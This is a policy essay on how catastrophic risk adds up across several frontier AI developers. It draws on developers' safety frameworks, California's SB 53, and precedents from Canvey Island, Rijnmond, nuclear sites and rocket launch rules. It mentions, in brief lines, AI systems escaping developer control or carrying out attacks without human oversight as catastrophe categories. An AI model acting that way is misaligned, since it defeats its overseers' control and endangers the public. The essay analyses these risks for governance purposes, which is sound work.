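# Adding Up Catastrophic Risk Across Frontier AI Developers

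## Why acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each decides for itself how much risk of catastrophe it will accept from its own models, including biological attacks prepared with a model's help and AI systems that escape human control. But the public bears the risk from every developer at once. This aggregate risk is the chance that all developers' combined activities cause at least one catastrophe in a given period, and it can be several times the risk that any single company has accepted.

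An invented example gives the scale. Suppose that eight developers each tolerate a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each runs exactly that risk. Any one of them then has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without one. If the risks are independent, meaning that a catastrophe at one developer makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all eight get through is 0.999 multiplied by itself eight times. Aggregate risk is what remains:

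1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.008, or about 0.8% a year.

If each of eight developers has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, each would cause one about once in a thousand years, but the public would face one about every 125 years. Over ten years, the eight developers have 80 chances to fail instead of eight, so the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 7.7%. In general, if n developers each run a yearly risk p, the aggregate risk over T years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵀ. Adding the individual risks gives nearly the same result when they are small (eight times 0.1% is 0.8%), but it slightly overstates the total because it double-counts cases in which two developers both fail.

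The figure also depends on what the 0.1% refers to. A release means making a model available for use, whether inside the company, through a paid service or as downloadable weights. If each of the eight developers applies the 0.1% to every release and makes three releases a year, the public faces a 0.1% chance of catastrophe 24 times a year.

| Illustrative case: the 0.1% applies to | One developer, one year | Eight developers, one year | Eight developers, ten years |
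|---|---|---|---|
| each developer, each year | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| each release, at three releases a year | 0.3% | 2.4% | 21% |

All of these totals assume independence, and weaknesses that developers share would change them.

### Risk, tolerance and threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm, following international safety standards. Analysts can express severity in deaths, injuries or money, or as an event such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. A 0.1% chance of a thousand deaths is a smaller risk than a 0.1% chance of a million deaths, so the sum above makes sense only if all eight developers mean the same thing by "catastrophe".

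A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk an actor will accept, ideally stated as the probability of a defined harm over a defined period. Koessler and colleagues, who use the term "risk threshold", give a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries use specific numbers. In US aviation, the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency in aviation.

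AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards. The developer tests whether the model has crossed it. This approach makes sense because a company can test what its model is able to do, whereas the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

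Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend that companies first set a risk tolerance, then work out which capabilities would breach it, and in practice rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, with little attention to how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way contain no probabilities that could be added up across developers.

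### Why no developer counts the others' share

Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it, while the company keeps the revenue from its releases. Economists call such harm an externality. Koessler and colleagues see risk tolerances as a way to make companies consider it, and regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set those tolerances.

The incentive to reduce risk is even weaker when there are several developers. In the illustrative case, a developer that halves its own risk lowers the yearly aggregate from 0.80% to 0.75%, and one that closes down lowers it to 0.70%. Either way, the company bears the full cost of its restraint, while the public still faces nearly all the original risk. Competitors may also take the company's customers.

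Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, observes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and calls this a collective action problem. Its previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

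*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a further motive. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic is right that one company cannot bring the total risk down alone. But each of the eight developers in the example could use the same argument to justify carrying on, and if all of them do, the total stays at 0.8%.

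### What developers commit to

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. The companies also promised to define when severe risks "posed by a model or system" would be intolerable, so the pledge dealt with models one at a time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

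These commitments leave a great deal to judgement. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Critical rating describes what Astra can do, not how likely anyone is to cause a catastrophe with it once the safeguards are in place.

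The most detailed check on the frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers scored the frameworks on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), with supporting quotations and reasons, and two others reviewed the scores. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

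None of the twelve frameworks expressed a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. The highest score on that criterion was 10%, which Meta received for hoping to encourage research on quantifying risks, and OpenAI and Magic received for defining severe harm in partly numerical terms. No company documented a process for setting a tolerance.

Some frameworks do put numbers on the harm, but their thresholds differ. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI counts harm as severe only when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Even if both companies published a probability, the two figures would describe different events.

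SaferAI's overall percentages deserve some caution. They depend on its choice of weights and many judgement calls, and they measure companies against a deliberately aspirational standard. SaferAI had also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42. It scored only published frameworks, so a company may have stricter rules in private. The zero on probabilities is more reliable, because anyone can check the frameworks for the number. A total for the industry must also cover companies with no framework. Stelling and colleagues counted six that had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and noted that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

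SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and both leading scorers have changed their rules since. OpenAI is still changing its rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, sets out the company's long-term aim of using safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The company was still working on a framework to codify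 the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after public release.

Anthropic has gone further towards adding up risk. The policy it adopted in February 2026, and had revised four times by July, requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", so the total covers one company's releases. Anthropic must analyse the wider industry only if it judges the risk from systems like its own to be high industry-wide and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models pose risk anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic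 recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold, but it doesn't define "strong" numerically.

That kind of argument rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's framework and in Anthropic's earlier one that let the company judge its safeguards by what competitors do. In the illustrative case, each of the eight developers could take the other seven as its baseline and correctly say that it adds only a small risk, raising the yearly total from 0.70% to 0.80%. The total would still be 0.80%.

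Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines may let absolute risk climb undetected across the industry. Their survey lists unresolved questions at each stage of risk management for frontier AI, including how to conceptualise risk so that it stays comparable between developers and "sensitive to ecosystem-level risk accumulation". They classify this as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that experts broadly agree but practice lags behind. That seems too optimistic, given that the same survey describes developers with no shared baseline. The survey also lists a smaller open problem, which is how to combine the different risks of a single system, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, into one verdict on whether the system is acceptable.

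Anyone who wants to know the aggregate risk, and to keep it within limits, has six tasks, in this order:

1. Choose the unit. This means settling which harm counts, over what period, and whether a probability attaches to a developer, a model or a release.
2. Estimate the probability of that harm for each developer, including those that publish nothing. Capability thresholds do not supply this number, so someone has to derive it.
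3. Add the estimates, allowing for ways in which one developer's failure makes another's more likely.
4. Set a ceiling on the total. A ceiling for the whole industry is a collective tolerance.
5. Divide the ceiling into shares, a step known as apportionment. If society would accept only 0.1% a year from all eight developers in the example, an equal share would be about 0.0125% each, an eighth of what each now allows itself.
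6. Check the total against accidents and near misses as they occur, and correct the estimates.

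## Adding up the risk of neighbouring plants: Canvey Island and Rijnmond

British regulators carried out the first three of these tasks in the 1970s, for a cluster of oil, gas and chemical plants on the Thames estuary. The cluster stretched nine miles, from Stanford-le-Hope in Thurrock to Canvey Island, where about 33,000 people lived. Two companies also had permission to build refineries on the island. Planners had dealt with each plant separately, and nobody had worked out the combined risk to residents.

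The island's member of Parliament, Sir Bernard Braine, had complained about this for years. One night in July 1974 he held up the House of Commons with what he later called the longest backbench speech in over a century, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament. At a public inquiry into one of the refineries in early 1975, an expert assessor proposed a study of all the risks in the area, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one site would set off another. The government agreed, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the new national safety regulator, began work in April 1976. It gave most of the job to the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. HSE expected to finish that year, but the study took two years and cost £400,000. When HSE published it in June 1978, the employment secretary told Parliament it was the first such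 inquiry in the country "and probably in the world" (Hansard, 1978).

### How the investigators built the total

The investigators started from a list of sites. Canvey Island had three: a British Gas terminal for imported liquefied natural gas, known as the methane terminal, and two oil storage depots. On the mainland were the Shell and Mobil refineries, a Calor Gas site and a Fisons fertiliser works with a large sphere of ammonia. The list also included three proposed developments (the two new refineries and an extension to Mobil's) and transport by road, rail, pipeline and ship. By Braine's count, the island's roads alone carried 56,000 hazardous loads a year.

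The team visited each plant and asked which accidents could hurt people outside the fence. Dunster, then HSE's deputy head, names the main dangers in *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk* as large releases of ammonia, hydrofluoric acid, liquefied natural gas, liquefied petroleum gas and flammable liquids. The team needed to know how often to expect each accident and how many people it would kill. The number of deaths depends on how far a gas cloud drifts before it thins out or catches fire, how far the heat and blast reach, and how many people live within that distance. To work this out, analysts run each release through a range of wind directions, weather conditions and ignition points, and give every combination its own probability, as Cox and Comer (1982) describe in *Development of Low-Cost Risk Analysis Methods for Process Plant*.

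The first total is individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person is killed by a hazard. For someone living at a given spot, it is

individual risk ≈ f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …,

where each f is the yearly frequency of one accident and each p is the chance that the accident kills a person at that spot. The second total is societal risk, the chance of events that kill many people at once, whoever they are. To find the yearly chance of more than 1,500 deaths, analysts add up the frequencies of all the accidents expected to kill more than 1,500 people, whichever plant they start in. Doing the same for other numbers of deaths produces an F-N curve, a graph of how often to expect events that kill N or more people, plotted against N.

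In sums like these, an accident missing from the list counts as zero risk. Analysts can't model every possible size of leak, so they choose a few typical failures to represent the rest. Cox and Comer stress that the chosen failures must cover the full range without gaps or overlaps.

### Accidents that spread from one plant to another

Studying each plant separately and then adding up the results would have missed knock-on accidents. If an explosion at one plant can break open a tank at another, the second plant has an extra way to fail. The deaths from both accidents also count as one event, which may then exceed 1,500 deaths even if neither accident would have alone.

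HSE put these accidents first in its instructions to the team, which was to determine the overall risks "arising from any possible major interactions between existing or proposed installations" (Hansard, 1978). The Canvey Island Conservative Association also sent in ten possible interactions for the team to examine (Hansard, 1978).

The team assessed interactions that could release ammonia and hydrogen fluoride, but it left some of the hardest cases for the companies to study. These included whether a fragment from an explosion could pierce the ammonia sphere at Fisons, and how likely a railway accident was beside it. HSE therefore published its totals before anyone had determined the risk from some of the knock-on accidents that had prompted the investigation.

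### The results and what HSE required

Dunster gives the main estimates, as yearly chances:

| Canvey and Thurrock, 1978 | Before improvements | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk, existing plants | 530 in a million (1 in 1,900) | 130 in a million (1 in 7,700) |
| Individual risk, existing and proposed plants | 920 in a million (1 in 1,100) | 140 in a million (1 in 7,100) |
| More than 1,500 deaths, existing plants | 1,700 in a million (1 in 590) | 300 in a million (1 in 3,300) |
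| More than 1,500 deaths, existing and proposed plants | 2,910 in a million (1 in 340) | 400 in a million (1 in 2,500) |

HSE decided that the existing risk had to be reduced, even if its estimates were somewhat too high. It also concluded that if the companies made the recommended improvements, all the existing plants could stay open and all three developments could go ahead. Canvey would then be safer than it was in 1978, even with the new plants.

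The table supports this, since 140 in a million is far below 530. But the companies could instead improve the existing plants and build nothing new, which would bring individual risk down to 130. Compared with that, the new plants would add only about 8% to individual risk, but they would raise the chance of more than 1,500 deaths by roughly a third. Braine called it "a lunatic conclusion" to tell people that their danger could fall by half or more and then to bring in two new hazards. HSE's baseline was the island as it stood, while Braine thought residents were owed the improvements whether or not the new plants were built. AI developers face the same choice of baseline when they argue from marginal risk, and they can't settle it by adding up the risks.

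The methane terminal accounted for about a third of the risk from the existing plants, and HSE expected that share to stay about the same after the improvements. HSE had "serious doubts" about whether British Gas should keep storing such large amounts of liquefied gas there. Ranking plants by their share of the risk is perhaps the most useful result of an area study, because a regulator can use the ranking to decide where to start.

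HSE could enforce its recommendations under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, though a company could choose a different measure if it showed that the result was equally safe. Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979) sets out the progress by the following April:

- British Gas had emptied a pipeline that carried liquefied petroleum gas, and expected to cut its stock of that gas from over 12,000 tons to about 3,000 within weeks.
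- One of the two ships serving the terminal had extra deck protection against spills, and the other was due to get it.
- Fisons was monitoring the purity of its ammonia, because impurities could weaken the sphere.
- The port authority had imposed a speed limit of eight knots on ships in the estuary.
- HSE had advised the local council to allow no further housing developments within about a kilometre of each hazardous site, although the council planned to permit some individual houses.

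Operators did not always comply with the general duties in the 1974 Act. Between June 1978 and October 1981, HSE served three enforcement notices on one of the high-risk sites and began one prosecution, according to Hansard (1981).

### Objections and replies

Critics questioned the quality of the estimates. Dunster writes that the team tried to be realistic but was almost certainly somewhat pessimistic, probably overstating either the probabilities or the numbers of casualties by no more than a factor of ten. But a minister told Parliament in August 1978 that HSE had asked the team to err on the side of pessimism throughout. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If every frequency is at most ten times too high, so is the total frequency. But if the casualty numbers are also ten times too high, the expected number of deaths could be a hundred times too high. Uneven pessimism would also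 distort the ranking of the plants, because the plant with the most pessimistic estimates would look like the worst.

HSE had reported that people in the study area ran about three times the usual risk. Braine objected that this was an average, and argued that families beside the methane terminal must face far more, perhaps ten times. The minister replied that the team had assessed specific places, and that five of them were on Canvey, fairly close to the island's three sites. Braine was right that an area average can conceal a very exposed minority. Reporting the risk place by place avoids this problem, and later analysts did so with contour maps.

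He also accused HSE of ignoring how people would behave in a disaster. The only two roads off Canvey met at one roundabout, and HSE advised people to stay indoors and shut the windows in most of the emergencies it considered. HSE replied that it would discuss a new road and emergency planning with the responsible authorities.

When asked in January 1979 to justify the one-kilometre zone, the government acknowledged that knowledge of how gases and vapours disperse was limited (Hansard, 1979). HSE had also left out an appendix in which British Gas argued that liquefied natural gas could not cause an unconfined explosion. Braine learned what the appendix was only by asking two parliamentary questions.

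Episodes like that did not help public trust. When the study team met about a thousand residents in June 1978, Braine said, it failed to convince them that the refineries would add little risk. HSE's experts said the plants would most likely never hurt anyone outside them. That was true on their own figures, but a 1 in 590 chance every year comes to about 5% over the thirty years that a resident might live there.

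### Why the 1981 figures were lower

In 1980 the government reopened the refinery inquiry to consider HSE's findings. The inspector broadly accepted the size of the risks and thought that the proposed refinery would add comparatively little, according to Hansard (1981). But after considering the total risk, he judged it wrong to leave the methane terminal, its largest source, so close to people's homes unless some foolproof way of protecting them could be found. The environment secretary therefore announced a separate inquiry into the terminal.

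HSE published its second Canvey report later in 1981. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a reference work for chemical engineers, critics had attacked the first report's method and the size of its estimates. HSE commissioned further work, revised the method and arrived at "rather lower" risks. In its 1992 guidance on the tolerability of nuclear risks, HSE put the chance of an accident that could cause more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year after improvements. It also used this figure as a yardstick for other hazards. The 1978 study had counted deaths rather than casualties, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

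The plants had also changed between 1978 and 1981. British Gas, for example, had emptied its pipeline and was running down its stocks. The drop in the estimates therefore reflects both safer plants and a different calculation. To separate the two effects, analysts would have to apply one method to the plants as they stood in each year. Anyone who tracks the aggregate risk from AI developers over time will face the same problem whenever the methods improve.

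### Rijnmond: six installations and no area total

The Dutch faced the same problem on a larger scale. The Rijnmond, the part of the Rhine delta between Rotterdam and the North Sea, had about a million people, five oil refineries and the world's largest harbour. In 1976 the local government, the Rijnmond Public Authority, issued a first note on the industrial hazards, and industry criticised it strongly, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. A commission called COVO then oversaw a pilot study, with industry closely involved. The consultants Cremer and Warner did the analysis, and the authority published it as a book in 1982.

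Ale writes in *Better science does not make decisions easier* (2014) that the study's purpose was to find out whether risk calculations could give meaningful results at all. The organisers chose six installations to illustrate different materials and technologies. Among them were stores of chlorine, liquefied natural gas and acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid used to make plastics. For each installation, the consultants produced risk contours (lines on a map joining places with equal individual risk), F-N curves and average death rates for employees and the public.

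Ale reports that the potential for disaster from these six alone was already high compared with, for instance, the risk of flooding in the Netherlands. Every party, including industry, had already done its best to make the estimates realistic. Industry did not want the result to become widely known, and the societal risk figures stayed secret for about five years.

So Rijnmond had six sets of results but no total for the area. Adding the six together would have given only a minimum, and no one could have scaled them up to the whole district, because the organisers had picked the installations for variety, not as a representative sample. The authority still wanted an area total, and it began an inventory of every installation in the district that could cause a major accident. Cox and Comer explain that the full method, which meant identifying every way a plant could fail and modelling the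 consequences, was far too laborious to repeat for everything in the inventory.

They worked out two cheaper methods. In the first, analysts calculate the consequences of a standard set of releases once, under all weather conditions. They then match each possible failure at a real plant to the nearest standard release and add up the frequencies. The second method skips individual failures and estimates a plant's risk from a few general features, such as how unreliable and how hazardous it is. Cox and Comer recommended the first for particular plants or complexes, and the second for ranking hazards or surveying very large numbers of plants. Dutch authorities later paid for software that automated the full calculation. The first version, finished in 1984, had 400,000 lines of code and needed a mainframe computer.

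The authority commissioned a second opinion from the Battelle-Institut, a research institute in Frankfurt. The Rijnmond Public Authority's *Review of Specific Calculation Methods for the Rijnmond Safety Study* summarises its findings. Battelle agreed with most of the models but thought that Cremer and Warner had underestimated the overall uncertainty. They had also left out two events that might add significantly to the risk: a storage tank failing at the same time as the wall built to catch its spills, and acrylonitrile reacting with itself and bursting its tank. Other corrections would mostly have lowered the estimates, because the consultants had ignored the shape of the land, which usually limits how far a spill or heavy gas cloud spreads, and the chance that people would smell a toxic cloud and escape. Battelle's criticisms therefore did not show whether the true risk was higher or lower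 than estimated.

The weakest numbers were the failure frequencies. Ale recalls that some of them were "the result of an afternoon negotiation between experts", and that later attempts did not produce better ones. Users also forgot the conditions attached to them. The standard frequency for a burst vessel, for example, already assumed that the vessel did not vibrate, yet some analysts lowered it further when a company took steps to reduce vibration. Supporters of a technology used the uncertainty to argue that the real risk was smaller than calculated, while opponents used it to argue that the risk was larger.

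### How later rules treat clusters

Other authorities took up the idea of an area study. In March 1980 the New South Wales Department of Environment and Planning began investigating the combined risk from existing and proposed installations around Port Botany in Sydney. In 1993 four United Nations organisations issued a manual on identifying and ranking industrial hazards across a whole area, and the IAEA later republished it in revised form.

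European law took a narrower approach. The first Seveso directive, adopted in 1982, was named after an Italian town that a chemical plant had contaminated with dioxin. It applied to sites holding more than set amounts of dangerous substances, and counted neighbouring installations together only if they belonged to the same manufacturer. The second directive, from 1996, added a rule on "domino effects". National authorities must identify groups of sites close enough together to make a major accident more likely or more serious. The companies in a group must exchange information and allow for the overall hazard in their safety reports and emergency plans. The third directive, from 2012, keeps this rule. None of the three directives requires anyone to calculate the total risk from a cluster or sets a limit on it.

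Britain still regulates major hazards under rules that came from these directives. Castle Point Borough Council's *Major industrial accidents* lists two sites on Canvey in the stricter category, and each has to produce its own safety report. HSE has also advised case by case on new buildings near hazardous plants. In 1992 it said it had assessed more than 5,000 such cases in fifteen years. It acknowledged that each would add very little to national risk, but that together they would eventually add a significant amount if nobody controlled them.

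### What made the Canvey total possible

The plants on the Thames had fixed locations, so the team could visit them, measure the distances between them and work out which homes a gas cloud would reach. The team also knew roughly how many people lived there. The risk from a frontier AI model isn't confined to one area, because people can use the model from almost anywhere and a biological attack prepared with its help could kill people in any country.

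Calculating the total risk also required an authority that could obtain the facts. HSE found that none of the companies had made a systematic attempt to examine "those few potentially serious events" that might harm their neighbours, so the information did not exist until HSE investigated. Public statements were also unreliable. In July 1978 the chairman of British Gas told a local newspaper that its Canvey installations were handling no liquefied petroleum gas. A week later a minister confirmed that the terminal was storing some. No single regulator has comparable powers over frontier developers across the United States, China and Europe.

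A regulator that lacks data can still put pressure on companies. When the Dutch authorities prepared a handbook for calculating the effects of chemical accidents, industry at first refused to share what it knew. The labour ministry published the handbook in 1978 anyway, despite its many deficiencies, and the authorities announced that they would use it to decide on permits. According to Ale, the companies then realised that better methods were in their own interest and joined the work.

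## Choosing what to count: the harm, the period and the unit

The Canvey Island investigators could add up the risks from different plants because one team estimated, for every plant, the yearly chance that it would kill people outside its fence. AI developers each write their own definitions, so nobody can add up their risk tolerances until those definitions match on the harm that counts as a catastrophe, the period, the unit of activity that the probability applies to, and the rule for deciding whether AI caused the harm.

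### Which harm counts

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI enacted in September 2025, sets a fairly low threshold for harm. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers any single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

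xAI's threshold is close to California's, while OpenAI's is far higher. Anthropic's 2023 policy was nearer to OpenAI's and spoke of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, notes. Kasirzadeh objects that such numbers lack a clear justification, and that a company could argue for a higher death toll in order to place its system in a lower risk class.

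The choice of death threshold can change the total tenfold. In the illustrative case, suppose four of the eight developers apply their 0.1% to incidents that kill more than 50 people, and the other four apply it to incidents that kill more than 1,000. Suppose also that one in ten of the incidents that kill more than 50 kills more than 1,000.

- For incidents with more than 1,000 deaths, the first four developers contribute 0.01% each and the other four 0.1% each. The total is about 0.44% a year.
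- For incidents with more than 50 deaths, the first four contribute 0.1% each and the other four 1% each. The total is about 4.3% a year.

Adding up the eight published figures gives 0.8%, which is not the chance of either event. The one-in-ten ratio is invented, and the real ratio probably differs between cyberattacks and biological weapons.

SB 53 counts both a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property and hurts nobody and an epidemic that kills a million people as catastrophes. The law also requires the harm to come from a "single incident". If criminals used a model to attack thirty hospitals over six months, and five patients died at each, the death toll would be 150. But if an auditor treated each attack as a separate incident, none of them would pass the threshold on deaths.

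Nuclear regulators have a similar problem defining a "large release" of radioactivity. Some set it at 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, and others define it as a release that would force people to move away for a long time, according to *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026). The British regulator sets separate targets for five bands of radiation dose, and another for accidents that kill 100 people. AI developers could likewise report the chance of more than 50, more than 1,000 and more than 100,000 deaths, with a separate set of thresholds for economic damage. Analysts could then calculate a total for whichever definition a law or framework uses.

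American nuclear regulators look at the risk of prompt death within a mile of a plant's boundary and of fatal cancer within ten miles. The risk from AI isn't tied to a place, so the figures should cover harm anywhere in the world.

### What AI has to have caused

A common legal test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened but for the model. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a minimum and suggest narrowing it to direct effects, which would include harm by malicious users but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. SB 53 requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, while the version of New York's RAISE Act proposed in 2025 was narrower, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

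When several developers offer similar models, the but-for test can leave a catastrophe out of the industry total. Suppose a terrorist group plans an attack with one company's model but could have used another's just as well. Neither model passes the test, so both companies record zero. Under the "materially contribute" test, the total could instead include the attack twice, because both companies would record it if the group used both models.

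For an industry total, it is better to ask whether the harm would have happened if no frontier models existed, and to count each event once. SB 53 partly takes this approach. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't exclude a harm by showing that a competitor's model provides the same information.

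Kasirzadeh would also include indirect causes, such as an AI arms race that makes war more likely. These may well matter more than some of the direct ones. But Kasirzadeh acknowledges that such long chains of events are hard to predict, and a total that included them would be mostly guesswork. Leaving them out is reasonable as long as whoever publishes the total says it covers only direct harm.

### Why a limit per reactor doesn't protect a site

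Nuclear regulators usually express their limits per reactor-year, meaning one reactor over one year. The survey by Gordon and colleagues, which drew on more than twenty national organisations, found that a common benchmark for accidents that damage a reactor's core was 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Many countries accept 1 in 10,000 for existing plants.

People who live near a nuclear plant, however, are exposed to all its reactors, and in 2017, 138 of the world's 192 nuclear sites had more than one. If a site had six reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage, the risk to the neighbours would depend on how much of that chance came from events, such as earthquakes, that would damage all six cores at once.

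| Illustrative six-reactor site | Yearly chance of damage to at least one core | Yearly chance of damage to two or more |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| A fifth of each reactor's risk comes from events that damage all six | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| All the risk comes from events that damage all six | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Every reactor meets its limit in all three cases. Adding up the six risks gives 6 in 10,000, or about 1 in 1,700, which is right only if the failures are independent. In the other two cases the sum overstates the chance of an accident, and it doesn't show that the accident could involve all six reactors.

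In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese plant with six reactors, and three of the reactor cores melted. Until then, analysts had mostly studied one reactor at a time. An early exception was a study of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire that considered two reactors, although the second was never built.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since assessed a whole site with two nearly identical reactors, two connected pools of spent fuel and a dry store. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, describe how the team estimated the chance of damage to both cores. The analysts listed the events that could affect both reactors, including power cuts, loss of cooling water, fires, earthquakes and high winds. They then looked for connections between the reactors, such as shared equipment, identical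 components, adjoining buildings and common procedures. They gave each important connection a coupling factor, which is roughly the chance that a failure at one reactor also occurs at the other. In simplified form, the calculation for each combination of failures is

yearly chance of damage to both cores = f × q × (c + q − cq),

where f is the yearly frequency of the shared event, q is the chance that it damages a given core, and c is the coupling factor. For illustration, take an event that happens once a century and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging each core. With no coupling, both cores suffer damage about once in 100 million years. With a coupling factor of 0.2, which the NRC team used for most failures of similar components, the figure is about once in 500,000 years.

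The coupling factors are the weak point because there are few records of failures that affected several reactors. The team therefore chose generic values meant to be too high rather than too low. For some earthquake damage, it assumed that if one reactor failed, the other would too.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has promoted this kind of analysis since Fukushima. An early IAEA report proposed risk measures for whole sites, and its *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) provides a method with practical examples. By 2019, regulators in some countries already required such assessments (NucNet 2019). Limits have changed more slowly. Britain calculates a whole site's risk of an accident that kills 100 people, but South Korea still calculates the risk of death for each reactor separately. Nearly all the limits on core damage and radioactive releases that Gordon and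 colleagues list are still per reactor-year.

### One limit for three rocket hazards

A limit also means little unless we know which hazards it covers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, used to limit debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects separately, each to 30 expected casualties per million launches. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit for all three hazards combined of 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches (100 per million).

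The old limits added up to 90 per million, so the total allowance barely rose. But operators could now use all of it on one hazard. A rocket whose only risk is 80 per million from debris now passes, though it would have failed under the old limits. For this reason NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center kept the old limit for its own flights. According to NASA's *Armstrong Range Safety Risk Criteria* (2025), the centre mostly tests experimental drones, whose only significant hazard is falling debris. The combined limit would have more than tripled the risk they were allowed to pose.

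The FAA also rounds estimates to one significant figure, so a launch with an estimated 149 casualties per million still passes. ACTA, a company that commented on the rule, objected that this made the limit 50% looser than Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. For one SpaceX flight, two equally valid methods had given failure probabilities about 40% apart. That is a good answer for a single launch, but over a hundred launches the rounding could still raise the total permitted risk by half.

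ACTA also found that the 2016 rule's separate allowances for launch and reentry do not cover a spacecraft that breaks down in orbit and later falls to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed that this risk went uncounted and explained that the law lets it license only deliberate reentries.

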